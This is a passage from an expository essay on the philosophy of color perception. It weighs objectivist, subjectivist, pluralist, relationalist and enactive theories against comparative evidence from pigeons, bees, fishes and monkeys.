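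Dennett thinks coevolution matters when scientists ask why things have the colors they do. A fruit may turn a particular red when it ripens because of the chemistry of sugar formation, but it may also turn that red because the animals that eat it had a certain pigment available for their eyes. He thinks objectivism discourages researchers from looking for the second kind of explanation.

Two examples in the commentary are meant to challenge the idea that color must be a property of surfaces. A chameleon changes color by altering the fine structure of its skin, and everyone accepts this as a real change. People are less willing to say that an animal has changed color if it gets the same protection by moving into different light. Since this trick may be just as useful to the animal, Dennett concludes that a biological account of color has equal reason to include it. However, the better a predator's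 color constancy, the less a change of lighting will fool it, so constancy gives biologists a reason to treat the two tricks differently.

The other example is a harmless species that mimics a bright red poisonous one. Dennett, who did not know of an actual case, imagines that the mimic's skin produces the red by a different physical route, so that the two species match in the light where their predators hunt but not in every light. On Hilbert's theory they have different colors, because their reflectances differ. Dennett says they have the same color in the way that matters, much as curtains can match woodwork without matching it under every lamp. The example is a good reason to accept a biological category of color broader than exact reflectance. It is less of a problem for objectivists who, like Byrne and Hilbert in their later work, group reflectances by their effects on the eye.

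The examples suggest that color and color vision can be defined only in terms of each other. Thompson and colleagues accept this circle and call it "informative". They say that scientists should classify an animal's perceptual states by the environmental properties it perceives, and those properties by the states in which the animal perceives them. Dennett agrees, and suggests that people resist the circle because they fear that if color has no independent definition in physics or neurology, it must consist of qualia, private qualities of experience that science can't describe. He thinks the enactive account removes this worry by explaining why things have the colors they do, why animals see them, and why no short, non-circular definition is possible.

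The circle is harmless as an account of how flowers and insect vision evolved. Slightly more conspicuous flowers attracted insects with the eyes of the time, and later insects evolved among those flowers, so each step depends only on earlier ones. A circular classification needs more defense, because two terms defined only by each other could fit almost anything. In practice, researchers avoid this problem by measuring each side separately, using a spectrometer for the petal and a choice of feeders for the bee. The circle is informative because they can do this, which is a problem for the view that animal and environment can't be described separately.

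### Could color still be in the head?

Thompson and colleagues argue, against Hardin's subjectivism, that a purely neural explanation of color leaves too much out. Among squirrel monkeys and spider monkeys, they report, all the males are dichromats and three-quarters of the females are trichromats. Describing the monkeys' nervous systems doesn't explain why both types persist. Biologists had proposed four explanations, all of which involve the forest or the group: that different types suit parts of the forest with different light, that a group benefits from having members of both types, that the numbers of each type balance the supply of certain fruits, or that the fruits evolved along with the monkeys' eyes.

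A subjectivist can accept all of them. The animals that graze on a plant may explain why it has thorns, but the thorns are still part of the plant. Likewise, the forest may explain why a monkey has a certain neural state, and the color may still be that state. Thompson and colleagues leave this reply open, because they say they are addressing Hardin's method, not whether color experience is a neural process. Their argument shows that neuroscience needs ecology, which they expect Hardin to accept.

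They also criticize Hardin for reviving Galileo's argument that colors would disappear with the last perceiver. They call it irrelevant, even "somewhat perverse", to imagine the world without animals when most of its colors evolved to be seen by them. But Humphrey's point is about how flowers came to have their colors, and that history doesn't settle Galileo's question of whether an existing flower would keep its color if every animal died. Hardin later published a revised version of the argument as *The virtues of illusion*.

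Other commentators also took the subjectivist side. McGilvray (1992) stated the position in the title *Colors really are only in the head*. Austen Clark, who wrote *Sensory Qualities*, contributed "Reductionism and subjectivism defined and defended". Werner Backhaus and Randolf Menzel study color vision in bees, Thompson, Palacios and Varela's main example of coevolution, but concluded that "colors appear only at a first naïve glance to be located in objects". Byrne and Hilbert quote them in *Color realism and color science* (2003) as an example of what may be the most popular opinion among color scientists. In the same passage, Backhaus and Menzel say that color arises somewhere in the brain but that nobody knows exactly where, or what a color sensation is, which gives them little basis for confidence about where colors are.

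### Is there room for a middle position?

Several titles in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* expressed doubts about a middle position as questions. Levine's was "Objectivism-subjectivism: A false dilemma?", Skarda's was "Ecological subjectivism?", and Kienker's was "Color enactivism: A return to Kant?"

John Locke had already taken a well-known position between the two extremes in 1690, when he held that color is a disposition of objects to cause certain sensations in perceivers. Thompson and colleagues say that their view differs because it doesn't connect a physical world with private sensations, and because it makes shapes and boundaries, as well as colors, relative to perceivers. Locke had treated shape as belonging to objects themselves. The second difference depends on the argument from perceiver-relativity, which they describe as conditional.

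A more recent theory, by the philosopher Jonathan Cohen, assumes less. Cohen holds that a thing has a color only for a kind of perceiver in a set of circumstances, so something red for one kind of perceiver may be green for another. Pace Giannotta objects that Cohen still takes perceivers and objects to exist independently before they are related. But Cohen's theory can allow a flower to have one color for bees and another for people without any claim about what surfaces are, and the biological evidence gives no reason to adopt a stronger theory.

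Thompson, Palacios and Varela face the charge of subjectivism because they say that color has to do with experience. They answer that what an animal perceives is also "ineliminably ecological", so nobody could reconstruct it from the animal's neurons alone. This answer separates them from Hardin only if the environment is part of what a color is, as well as part of its history.

Kant argued that the objects people know must conform to the mind's own forms of understanding, and Pace Giannotta welcomes the comparison with the enactive account as a sign that knower and known depend on each other. On the enactive account, however, the forms vary from species to species and biologists can investigate them. A Kantian might then ask how biologists get outside their own forms. Thompson and colleagues say that the standard models describe the world of bricks and grass in relation to the capacities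 of higher primates. If that were true of every description, a biologist's account of a pigeon's environment would be a primate's account too. But people have measured the ultraviolet patterns on petals, which they can't see, so a scientific description can go well beyond the senses of the animal that produces it.

The research that Thompson, Palacios and Varela proposed would depend on better ways to describe local light, reflectances and animal coloration from an animal's own point of view. They suggested recording how rapidly reflectance rises and falls across the spectrum. In human surroundings, about 98% of reflectances go through no more than one and a half cycles in 300 nanometers, but the reflectance of bird feathers varies faster, so a bird may need more kinds of receptor to tell feathers apart. They also called for studies of the nerve cells that process color in fishes and birds,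 and of how color combines with shape and texture to form the objects that different animals see. The latter studies would test step three of the argument from perceiver-relativity, for example by checking whether a bee and a bird divide the same patch of flowers into different objects.

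## Is it the job of color vision to represent the surfaces of objects?

Even if surfaces exist whether or not any animal distinguishes them, an objectivist still has to explain why color experience should be about their reflectance, when eyes also respond to lamps, skies and shadows. Matthen argued in 1988 that reflectance is special because the function of color vision is to detect it. His argument depends on representationalism, the view that a perceptual state is defined by how it represents the world.

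### Matthen's argument from biological function

A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts. Gary Hatfield, in *Color Perception and Neural Encoding* (1992), counts Matthen among the philosophers who define biological function this way: a system's function is whatever it does that explains, through evolution, why organisms of that type have it. Matthen uses this idea to work out what a perceptual state represents:

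1. A perceptual state represents whatever it has the function of detecting.
2. The states that color vision produces have the function of detecting surface reflectance.
3. So those states represent surface reflectance.
4. So color is surface reflectance.

Defining a state's content by its function allows for error, because a state can fail to do what it evolved to do. If it instead represented whatever caused it, it could never be wrong. Matthen thinks such errors occur even in healthy animals, and calls them "normal misperception". Dedrick explains in *Objectivism and the Evolutionary Value of Colour Vision* that the visual system in these cases is working properly but lacks the information to distinguish every difference in reflectance. Metamers are one example. Matthen treats the blue of the sky as another, since the sky has no surface whose reflectance an eye could detect.

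Matthen defends this tolerance of error by saying that an animal does better with an imperfect indicator than with none, and that insisting on accuracy shows "a touching, but quite unbiological devotion to truth". His defense is reasonable for an occasional metamer but harder to accept for the sky, which people with healthy eyes see as blue on every clear day. The only reason to call this a mistake is the theory that color vision is for representing the surfaces of objects.

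Thompson, Palacios and Varela argue that even if color vision has the function of detecting reflectance, it doesn't follow that color is reflectance. The height of the mercury in a thermometer has the function of indicating temperature, but it isn't the temperature. A subjectivist could likewise say that color is only the sign by which an animal detects reflectance. To rule this out, Matthen has to assume that color is whatever color experience represents. That assumption is natural, since a tomato's redness seems to belong to the tomato, but Hardin considers that appearance an illusion and so has no reason to grant the assumption. Thompson and colleagues complain that objectivists often beg the question by building objectivism into their theories of perception.

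Objectivists don't have to argue in Matthen's way. Byrne and Hilbert, in *Color realism and color science*, agree that a successful scientific theory of mental content could settle the matter by showing that experiences of red represent a type of reflectance. But they think no such theory is well enough developed, and they don't find any of the existing ones convincing. They try only to make it credible that colors are physical properties. Refuting Matthen's argument would therefore not refute their version of objectivism.

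### What else color vision does

Thompson and colleagues also reject the claim that color vision has the single function of detecting reflectance. Besides indicating the weather and the time of day, the color of the light may help an animal find its way. In 1986 Nuboer suggested that pigeons distinguish short wavelengths so well because they have adapted to the colors of a clear sky, which range from white near the sun to a saturated violet and ultraviolet at right angles to it. Pigeons navigate by the sun's position, and they could use this gradient to locate the sun when a cloud hides it. If Nuboer is right, Matthen would have to classify the color perception that pigeons use to navigate as misperception.

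Thompson, Palacios and Varela also draw evidence from fishes. Deep-sea fishes have a single pigment, which on one interpretation gives them the best contrast for seeing movement, given the light that reaches them. Species in brighter water have a greater variety of pigments, perhaps because each needs to see different things. Fishes that migrate between rivers and the sea change their mixture of two pigment families, rhodopsins and porphyropsins, with the season and time of day.

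This evidence is weaker than it looks. Deep-sea fishes with a single pigment can't distinguish wavelengths independently of brightness, so the function of their pigment doesn't show what color vision is for. A fish that adjusts its pigments to the season's light might still use them to detect surfaces. Animals that use the color of the background are stronger examples. The color of open water or sky can make an object in front of it stand out, and an animal that benefits from this contrast is using the color of something that has no surface.

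Byrne and Hilbert reply to a related objection, that animals need to find food and have no use for reflectance as such. They answer that flight is also useful only because it helps animals do other things, such as find food and mates, yet natural selection could still favor it. Likewise, if reflectance is a good guide to ripeness, selection can favor an eye that detects reflectance. This answers the objection well, but it doesn't cover animals that use the color of the light itself.

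For those animals, Byrne and Hilbert use a narrower definition of color vision, which Hilbert had proposed in 1992. By the usual test, an animal has color vision if it can distinguish some pair of wavelengths regardless of their brightness. Hilbert considers this necessary but not sufficient, because two animals could pass the test while representing different properties. On the narrower definition, a fish that uses wavelength only to pick out shapes against the background light doesn't have color vision. The restriction makes sense if the question is whether tomatoes are red, but it means that no such fish could count against the claim that color vision represents reflectance. The definition also doesn't exclude the pigeon, which may use the same cones to judge seeds and to get information from the sky.

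Byrne and Hilbert also avoid saying that people misperceive every colored light. They replace reflectance with what they call "productance", which covers the light that a thing emits or transmits as well as the light it reflects. If a surface reflects a share *r* of the light at some wavelength and emits an amount *e* of its own, its productance under an illumination *i* is

(r · i + e) / i

A lamp that reflects half the light reaching it and emits 3 units of its own has a productance of 0.8 in a light of 10 units and of 2 in a light of 2 units. Productance is therefore relative to a light, but the lamp has both values whichever light is shining on it. This allows Byrne and Hilbert to say that stoplights really are red and beer really is amber. That is a clear improvement on saying that we normally misperceive their colors, though it gives up the simple idea that color is what a surface does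 with the light it receives.

The term "color vision" may lead us to overlook how many uses an animal has for wavelength. Kathleen Akins's chapter on what she calls "spectral vision" in *Carving Our Destiny* (2001) begins with M.S., a patient who lost color vision through brain damage. People with this condition typically say that the world looks gray or washed out, and they do little better than chance on standard color tests. Yet experimenters found that M.S. could still see the border between two adjoining patches that differed only in wavelength. A human brain can evidently use wavelength to find shapes without producing any color experience, so the receptors and channels behind color vision probably didn't evolve only to produce color experience.

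### Does useful perception have to be accurate?

If detecting reflectance isn't the only function of color vision, Thompson and colleagues have a further reason not to judge imperfect color constancy by an engineer's standard. They add that even color vision perfectly suited to an animal might have only approximate constancy, because the animal may benefit from noticing changes in the light.

Dedrick goes further and argues that a perceptual system can be useful because it is inaccurate. In an example from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, one species always identifies predators correctly, but so slowly that its members have only three seconds left before they are eaten. Another species reacts quickly, often to harmless things, and survives better. However, the example doesn't separate usefulness from representation. The quick animal's alarms are false only because they represent a predator that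 isn't there, so Matthen could count them as normal misperceptions. To refute Matthen, Dedrick needs a case in which the animal isn't trying to detect the property.

Dedrick's account of metamers comes closer to providing one. If an opponent channel receives a red signal of 3 and a green signal of 7, its output is green at a strength of 4. A red signal of 6 and a green signal of 10 produce the same output. Matthen would say that the eye has failed to register a difference in reflectance. Dedrick suggests that the visual system's function may be to reduce a very complicated set of stimuli to a manageable number of perceived differences, in which case it has done its job. Both descriptions fit the same measurements, but evidence about whether the lost differences matter to the animal might favor one of them. Byrne and Hilbert note that metamers seem to be uncommon among natural objects.

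Hilbert's defense of objectivism in 1992 drew on Matthen's theory of content and on the psychologist Roger Shepard's evolutionary explanation of why people have three-dimensional color vision. Shepard, who also wrote the commentary *What in the world determines the structure of color space?*, proposed that natural daylight varies in about three ways, so the visual system needs three dimensions to correct for this variation and keep the colors of surfaces constant. This would connect the number of dimensions to detecting surfaces. But squirrels, with two dimensions, and pigeons, with at least four, live in the same daylight, so daylight alone can't determine the number.

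Thompson replied to Hilbert, Matthen and Shepard in 1995 that the function of color vision is to provide perceptual categories that an animal can apply to objects in a stable way as conditions change. A bird looking for ripe fruit needs the fruit to stay in the same category in sun and shade, but the exact color it sees can vary. His proposal explains why color constancy is useful and why it need only be approximate. It applies equally well to the feather colors that guide mating.

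An objectivist could accept most of this. Byrne and Hilbert identify colors with types of reflectance, each of which includes many different reflectance curves, and these types are also stable categories of objects. The remaining disagreement is whether a fruit belongs to such a category independently of the animals that use the category. Thompson's account of the function of color vision doesn't settle this, because a category can be useful to a bird whether the bird's evolution created it or only made the bird sensitive to it.

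### Two feathers and four theories

The theories differ on a simple case. Suppose two feathers reflect the same share of light at every wavelength from 400 to 700 nanometers, but one reflects 30% of the ultraviolet light at 370 nanometers and the other reflects 5%. They look exactly alike to a person, but a pigeon, whose vision extends to about 350 nanometers, can tell them apart.

| Theory | Do the feathers differ in color? | Who is right? | What counts as misperception? |
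|---|---|---|---|
| Objectivism with one property for all species | Yes | The pigeon | Failing to register a surface's reflectance |
| Pluralism | Only in the colors that pigeons see | Both | Seeing a surface as having a color that it lacks, among the colors one's own kind can see |
| Relationalism | Yes for pigeons, no for people | Both | Mainly a mistaken judgment about how a thing looks to others or in another light |
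| Enactive approach | Only in relation to each animal's way of life | Both | Not yet settled |

The pigeon's extra receptor type doesn't let it see every color difference that a person sees. Human and pigeon cones have different sensitivities, so some pairs of surfaces can match for the pigeon and differ for the person. Objectivists who identify color with a single property therefore can't just say that the pigeon sees more than the person does. They have to accept that every species misses differences that another can see, and that only an instrument that measured the whole reflectance curve would get every color right. Their theory is consistent, but it implies that all animals normally misperceive color.

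Pluralists hold that each kind of animal detects a different family of physical properties, and that a feather can have properties from many families at once. Allen (2009) defends a view of this type in *Inter-species variation in colour perception*. A thing can't be both circular and square, but it can be both square and heavy, because shape and weight are different kinds of property. Allen argues that human colors and pigeon colors also differ in kind. Human hues form a closed circle with no room for the extra hues that pigeons presumably see, so the two sets of colors don't share one color space. Allen adds that an object can fail to look pigeon-green to someone without looking as if it isn't pigeon-green, so a person who can't see the ultraviolet difference isn't mistaken about it.

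Pluralists have to explain which animals share a family of colors. Allen assigns the families to species, so that people who disagree about a color can still be wrong. But among the squirrel monkeys that Thompson and colleagues describe, the males are dichromats and most females are trichromats. If a species has only one family of colors, half of these monkeys seem to misperceive colors all their lives. If each type of eye has its own family, people with different types of eye should have different families too. Byrne and Hilbert report that men fall into two broad groups in color-matching tests, because the peak absorption of their long-wave cone pigments differs by about 5 nanometers.

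Byrne and Hilbert accept that goldfish and people can both be right about the color of a thing, but they don't say the same of people who disagree with each other. When 50 people with normal color vision chose the wavelength that looked purely green, their choices ranged from 490 to 520 nanometers. Byrne and Hilbert say that many people must misperceive such exact shades, even if nobody can find out which ones. They may be right, since people rarely judge exact shapes and distances correctly either. But we can check shape with a ruler, and they concede that color has no such independent test.

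Cohen doesn't have to decide where one family of colors ends and the next begins, because his relationalism makes color relative to the perceiver and the circumstances in every case. But this makes it hard to count any perception of color as a mistake. If a blue shirt looks black under a shop's lamp, a relationalist can say that the shirt is black for that shopper in that light. The shopper's only mistake is to expect it to look black outdoors. Allen objects that some people surely do misperceive colors, and that views of this kind have trouble with color constancy. Such views easily explain why a thing looks different in different lights, but not why it also seems to have kept its color.

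### Which representational theories survive

The comparative evidence is strongest against theories on which color vision represents the same property in every species. Matthen's 1988 argument is the clearest example. But the argument can be restated for one species at a time, and the comparative evidence does not show that this version is wrong. If a bee's visual states have the function of detecting one kind of property and a pigeon's have the function of detecting another, then bee colors are the first kind and pigeon colors the second.

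Thompson concluded in 1995 that the differences between animals refute both objectivism and externalism, the view that the content of a perceptual state is something in the perceiver's surroundings. That conclusion is too strong, because an externalist can let this thing vary from species to species, as long as each species has one. The pigeon's several uses for color vision are a more serious difficulty. If the same visual state helps a pigeon to recognize a berry and to find the sun, anyone who defines content by function has to decide which of these the state represents. Byrne and Hilbert don't face this problem in the same form, because they don't define content by function.

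Matthen moved away from the single-property theory in the following decade. Byrne and Hilbert cite Matthen's 1999 work for the objection that some animals use color vision to respond to the light rather than to surfaces. According to Allen, Matthen had by then given up on understanding color in general by starting from human experience, and had concluded that color is a "disunity". Matthen later defended "pluralistic realism", the view that different animals perceive different properties, all of them real. Allen thinks these properties are still united as colors because they all depend on how objects affect light. This connection is loose, but it is enough to explain why biologists can study color vision in bees and birds as one subject.

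### Misperception on the enactive approach

The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta breaks more sharply with representationalism. She treats colors as properties of the perceptual interactions between perceivers and objects, so red is a way of seeing a tomato, not a property of the tomato or the brain. On her view, perception succeeds by being useful to the perceiver rather than by matching properties that already exist. The person and the pigeon can therefore see the two feathers differently without either perceiver being wrong.

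In *Colour Vision*, Thompson also defends a relational account, which he calls "ecological" because it describes the perceiver as an active animal in an environment. Byrne and Hilbert doubt that this adds much to the older theory that colors are dispositions to affect perceivers. They imagine a car company that shapes its cupholders to fit a coffee company's cups, and a coffee company that adjusts its cups in return. The two shapes develop together, but this doesn't make shape any less physical. They also object that Thompson doesn't specify which perceivers and conditions determine the colors of things, which leaves it unclear when an animal has seen a color wrongly.

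Success in action can't simply replace accuracy about color as the standard for perception, because an animal can have either without the other. Enactivists might say that an animal misperceives when its perception guides it badly. But a pigeon that pecks at a red bead may have seen the bead's color correctly and been wrong only about whether it was food. Another pigeon might see a berry's color wrongly in strange light and eat it anyway.

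Palacios, who co-wrote "Ways of Coloring", returned to this problem in *Missing Colors* (2017), written with Escobar and Céspedes. They write that enactivists still lack a framework for explaining misrepresentation, or for deciding whether different animals could have similar color experiences. *Back to representationalism* (2017), a commentary on their article, describes their solution as a weak form of representationalism. Their solution gives a role to prior information, as some machine-vision systems do when they combine an image with expectations about what is likely, and it allows the body as well as the brain to take part in representing. This makes room for misrepresentation, because an animal's expectations can be false, but enactivists who accept it must also explain what makes an expectation false without appealing to a world whose properties are settled in advance.
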